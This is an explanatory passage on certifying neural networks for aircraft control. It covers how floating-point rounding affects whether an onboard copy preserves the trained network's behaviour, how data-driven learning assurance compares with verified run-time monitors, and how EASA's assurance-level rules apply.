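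Small differences in arithmetic can change a network's output. If a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers adds 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 from left to right, it gets 1. If it adds the last two first, it gets 0, because the format cannot hold −99,999,999 exactly and rounds it to −100,000,000. A network does thousands of additions, and each compiler or chip may order them differently.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, calculate how much difference a project can tolerate. The team comes from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. If R is the largest error the designer allows on the test data, and e is the largest error of the trained network, the version on the aircraft may differ from the trained one by at most

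$$\varepsilon = R - e$$

If the designer allows an error of 2 degrees and the trained network's error never exceeds 1.6 degrees, the copy may differ from the network by up to 0.4 degrees. If the network's error can reach 2 degrees, the copy must match it exactly.

A description can specify the network in four degrees of detail:

1. the mathematical formulas;
2. the number format, such as 32-bit, and what happens when a value exceeds its range;
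3. the exact order of every operation;
4. the processor instructions and registers, so that the results match bit for bit.

More detail takes more work but leaves more of the error allowance for the trained network. In Valot and colleagues' industrial examples, copies of the trained network kept the required properties even when they used less precise numbers or ran on embedded hardware. Developers then don't have to repeat all the checks done on the trained network.

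The method compares the two versions on a set of test inputs, so it does not cover every input. A tiny difference between their outputs can also change which option a network chooses. If ACAS Xu scores "clear" at 0.500 and "weak left" at 0.501, a difference of 0.002 could change the advice. For the same reason, a Reluplex proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not automatically apply to the rounded version on board.

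### Assuring the data or bounding the network

Learning assurance is meant to establish confidence in the network itself. The alternative, run-time assurance, uses a simple verified monitor to limit what the network can do.

The main argument for learning assurance is that it works for networks of any size and for tasks that have no simple check. For example, if a network is the only system on board that can find the runway, a monitor has nothing to compare the network's answer with.

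The argument against it is that testers run out of data long before they reach the required confidence. Suppose they want to be 95% confident that a camera network misplaces the runway on fewer than one approach in 100,000. By the same calculation that gave three billion hours for 10⁻⁹, they need about 300,000 approaches without an error. A camera that films a one-minute approach at 30 frames a second records 1,800 images, but they all show the same runway in the same light and weather, so they count as little more than one. Rare conditions are also the most likely to be missing from the data. Training data from ordinary flights would probably not include the false sensor spikes that led to the Qantas upset, for example.

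Applicants can respond by narrowing the conditions in which the network may operate. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give the example of limiting a vision system to the hours between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and checking in flight that conditions match the training data. A clock can enforce the hours, but deciding whether an image resembles the training images is much harder and may require another learned function with the same problems.

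With a monitor, most of the evidence concerns a small conventional program, which existing standards cover. Engineers could also retrain the network without revisiting the monitor's level A evidence, if partitioning keeps the two apart.

But a monitor needs a rule that separates safe from unsafe behavior, and a simple one may not be enough. If the elevator limiter checked a learned controller's commands, it would stop the controller from exceeding 10 degrees at high speed, but not from holding 9 degrees of nose-down elevator near the ground. To prevent that, a monitor would also need to know the aircraft's height, its rate of descent and how quickly the backup could recover, and would have to allow for normal landings.

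A monitor reduces the evidence needed about the network's own error rate but does not remove the need for it. By Rushby's formula, if there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor has a fault, the network can go wrong no more than once in a million flights for the combined risk to stay at 10⁻⁹ per flight. Showing that takes about three million error-free flights, instead of the three billion needed without a monitor. Simulators could supply that many for a network whose inputs are speeds and angles, but it is much harder to simulate what a camera sees.

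Neither approach currently gives a manufacturer a clear way to let a network control the elevators. Under the ARP4754 guides, a manufacturer would usually develop the monitor to level A and the network to level C. EASA's concept paper recommends monitors with conventional backups where learning assurance leaves gaps, but it rules out lowering the level of any item in the learned part of a system. A network whose failure could be catastrophic would therefore stay at level A however good its monitor is, and EASA will not yet accept a network at that level.

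The rule makes sense while experience with these systems is limited, but it removes most of the reason to build the monitor. EASA said it would revisit the restriction as experience grows. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the paper's opening chapters, the proposed Issue 03 would allow a reduction of one level for systems that make flying safer overall. That might admit some level B functions, such as collision avoidance. It would not apply to catastrophic failure conditions, so a network that could cause a crash by moving the elevators would still be excluded.
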